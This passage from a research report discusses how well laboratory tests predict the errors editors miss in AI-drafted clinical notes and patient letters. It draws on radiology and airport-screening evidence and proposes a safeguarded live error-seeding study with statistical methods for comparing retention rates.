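Miglioretti and colleagues also tested whether the radiologists who did best on a test set did best in practice. On sets with 15 relatively hard-to-find cancers, the correlation for sensitivity was 0.46, where 1 would mean that both settings ranked everyone identically. The uncertainty was large (95% interval 0.16 to 0.69). On sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero.

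Chance makes any such correlation look weaker than it is. The radiologists had seen an average of only 26 cancers each in the three years of practice before the first tests, so a few lucky or unlucky cases could change someone's ranking a lot. But chance doesn't easily explain why the sets with 30 cancers were worse predictors, because more cancers should give a more reliable score. Those sets may have measured how well people find cancers when they expect many of them, which could be a somewhat different skill. If the same is true of editing, an experiment that plants errors in half of its letters may be poor at predicting who misses errors when they are rare.

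Other studies have found some relationship between test-set results and performance at work. Miglioretti and colleagues review earlier work that found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 on some measures and none on others. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* linked the scores of 41 readers to changes in their cancer detection rates at work. Readers who found more cancers in the test tended to improve more (correlation 0.69). But so did readers who wrongly flagged more normal cases, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more women.

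How a laboratory ranks errors by difficulty matters as much as how it ranks people. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, so a laboratory test would have classed them as easy. Only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so some of the seven misses could have been bad luck. Still, an employer would be unwise to leave a type of error out of its checks just because everyone caught it in a laboratory.

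### Evidence from AI tools in use

Hospitals have published a good deal about AI drafts in daily use, although little of it concerns the errors that remain after editing.

In the UC Davis pilot, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI tool and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real information that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

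The physicians rated the drafts and not the signed notes, so the pilot did not measure how often errors stayed in the notes. In separate data from the tool's vendor, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. If that share held for the whole pilot, about 1,120 notes went into patients' records unedited. With the same edit rate, about 60 of these would have contained a potentially serious error if physicians left good and bad drafts unedited equally often, and none would have if physicians edited every draft that had such an error.

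Heavy editing may not mean that a draft contained many errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, but changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family doctors reported errors in some of their drafts and changed a median of 8%. The specialists may have been rewriting the notes in their own style. However, there were only three of them, and the notes they rated may not be the ones with editing data.

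Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, looked at the edits themselves. They compared drafts with finished text in 200 notes by 73 clinicians and sorted the edits into 713 units. Forty percent of these involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. Only 7% involved tone or degree of certainty. One clinician, for instance, changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID". (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day.)

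Guo and colleagues found that clinicians correct facts as well as wording, whereas many of the beginners who edited audio descriptions only polished the wording. But they chose only notes that clinicians had edited, and they counted changes, not missed errors.

A proper audit would count errors in the same notes before editing and after sign-off. *For the record* comes closest, reporting that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, where physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, but the tasks were very different. Speech recognition often produces a garbled word that looks wrong, while Biro and colleagues planted mistakes in fluent replies. The speech-recognition figures also count notes, not errors, so a note that went from five errors to one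 would show no improvement.

#### Drafts that nobody uses

Laboratory participants have to edit the draft they are given, whereas clinicians usually don't use theirs. Hu and colleagues review several live studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one study and 20% in another. In a third, the share was 17.5% at first and 35.8% at a later follow-up, which also included nurses. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians at NYU Langone Health started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one.

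The choice of whether to use a draft can matter more than the retention rate. In the automated check of replies described earlier, clinicians used few of the drafts, and those had fewer errors on average than the rest. Per 1,000 drafts, there were about 655 errors, only 23 of them in drafts that clinicians used. At a retention rate of 45%, people who had to edit all 1,000 drafts would send about 295 errors, while the clinicians would have sent about ten. Experimenters can reproduce this choice by giving participants a button that discards the draft and opens a blank page.

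#### Few complaints

Patients often can't tell that a document contains an error, so managers may wrongly take a lack of complaints as a sign that editors are catching the errors. A patient who reads "six months" usually has no reason to suspect that the notes have "six weeks", and is even less likely to notice a missing warning. Patients who become ill may blame the illness rather than an error in what they read.

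Suppose a department sends 10,000 letters a year and 500 of the drafts contain an error. At a retention rate of 45%, 225 of those errors reach patients. If one patient in ten notices, and one in five of those complains, the department gets four or five complaints. At 90%, it would get nine. Complaints could easily vary by that much from year to year, so the manager couldn't use them to tell a department that misses 45% of errors from one that misses 90%.

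### How live seeding works

Airports use live seeding on a large scale, through a system called threat image projection. The software occasionally takes an X-ray image of a weapon or explosive from its library and merges it with the X-ray of a passenger's bag, so the screener sees, for example, a gun that isn't there.

If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the gun was a test and removes it from the image, so the screener can examine the real bag again. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reveals the miss. The software records each result, so managers can calculate a screener's hit rate over weeks or months. False alarms are harder to score, because a bag with no projected weapon may still contain something worth searching for.

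The immediate message also trains the screener. This helps security, but it means the hit rate comes from people who are regularly reminded to look for weapons. An employer that wants to know how people edit without reminders should reveal the results only at the end.

An airport screener who misses an image of a gun projected onto an X-ray of a bag puts nobody in danger, because the bag contains no gun. A wrong dose in a letter to a real patient is dangerous, so an employer that plants errors in such letters needs stronger safeguards than an airport does.

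Evans and colleagues avoided the danger by inserting complete cases under fictitious names. The radiologists had given written consent. They learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report, and the researchers blocked every inserted case from official interpretation. None reported recognising a test case during the nine months. This shows that people can consent to live seeding without being able to spot the tests, although these radiologists may have worked more carefully because they had agreed to it.

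Invented patients are the safest choice for letters too, and they suit a large department where nurses answer messages from people they have never met. A nurse in a small clinic would notice an unfamiliar name. There, the researcher may have to plant errors in letters to real patients, with a gate that holds every seeded letter:

1. The researcher saves the correct letter before planting anything, and never alters the patient's notes. Urgent letters are off limits.
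2. The software attaches a hidden label to the seeded draft and blocks every way out, including printing, copying and saving to the patient's record.
3. When the nurse presses "send", the software stores the edited letter for scoring and holds it.
4. A second clinician takes out any planted error that remains, checks the nurse's other changes against the notes, and releases the letter the same day.
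5. Each evening, someone confirms that the number of seeded letters equals the number held and resolved. If the numbers differ, seeding stops.

The gate should also be built so that a software fault delays a letter instead of sending it. The researcher can test this with letters to invented patients before involving real patients.

A gate can't stop an editor from acting on a false statement. A nurse who reads "50 mg" in the draft might ring the pharmacy before finishing the letter. The most dangerous errors therefore belong only in letters to invented patients, even though this makes the live test less complete.

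Staff should consent before any errors are planted, and they should be free to refuse. The consent form should mention both the planted errors and the gate. It is sensible to wait several weeks after they consent before planting the first error, so that they have time to return to their usual habits.

### A study that would test prediction

To test whether laboratory results predict errors in real work, the same professionals need to edit drafts containing the same kinds of errors, with the same software, in both settings. Suppose 100 nurses take part. The researcher prepares 120 errors and plants 12 of them in the drafts each nurse edits in the laboratory and a different 12 in the drafts that nurse edits in live work. Every error appears equally often in both settings, so the errors are no easier in one than in the other. Half of the nurses do the laboratory part first.

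The part of the study done during real work can keep errors rare by running for six months. A nurse who edits 25 letters a day for 120 working days sees 3,000 letters, so 12 with planted errors make up 0.4%. In the laboratory, the same 12 errors might be spread over 60 letters, a rate of 20%, which is similar to the rates researchers use.

#### Testing the level

The researcher compares the two retention rates, overall and for each type of error. Under the same assumptions as before about how much people and errors vary, each overall rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the study could easily detect a gap as large as the one in breast screening (12% versus 30%).

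Laboratory results can still be useful if error rates differ between the laboratory and real work. If nurses left in about twice as many errors of every type at work, an employer could double a laboratory rate to get a reasonable estimate of the workplace rate. If the rate at work were slightly higher for wrong facts but three times as high for omissions, the employer would need a separate conversion for each type.

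The study wouldn't show why the rates differed, because error prevalence, stakes and familiarity all change between the settings. A second laboratory session with rarer errors would help isolate the effect of prevalence, but it would need many more letters.

#### Testing the ranking

The researcher also calculates the correlation between nurses' scores in the two settings. Because each nurse has only 12 chances in each, luck will weaken this correlation. Statisticians describe how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people as reliability:

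reliability = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

As in the design effect, k is the number of errors per person and r is the within-person correlation. If r is 0.2, reliability is 0.75 with 12 errors per person, 0.5 with four, and 0.2 with one.

The expected correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.8, a study with 12 errors in each setting should find about 0.6. With 12 errors in the laboratory but only one at work, it should find about 0.3, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that laboratory results hardly predict errors at work. Reports should give both the raw correlation and the one corrected for unreliability.

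The same comparison works for errors. Each of the 120 errors goes to ten nurses in the laboratory and ten others at work, so the researcher can check whether the errors nurses miss most often in the laboratory are also the ones nurses miss most often at work.

Laboratory results might predict the ranking of errors in real work better than the ranking of nurses, or the reverse. If only the ranking of errors holds in real work, an employer could use laboratory studies to decide which passages need a second check, but shouldn't use them to judge individual nurses. If only the ranking of nurses holds, an employer could use the studies to help choose nurses for training, but would need evidence from live work to decide what the training should cover.
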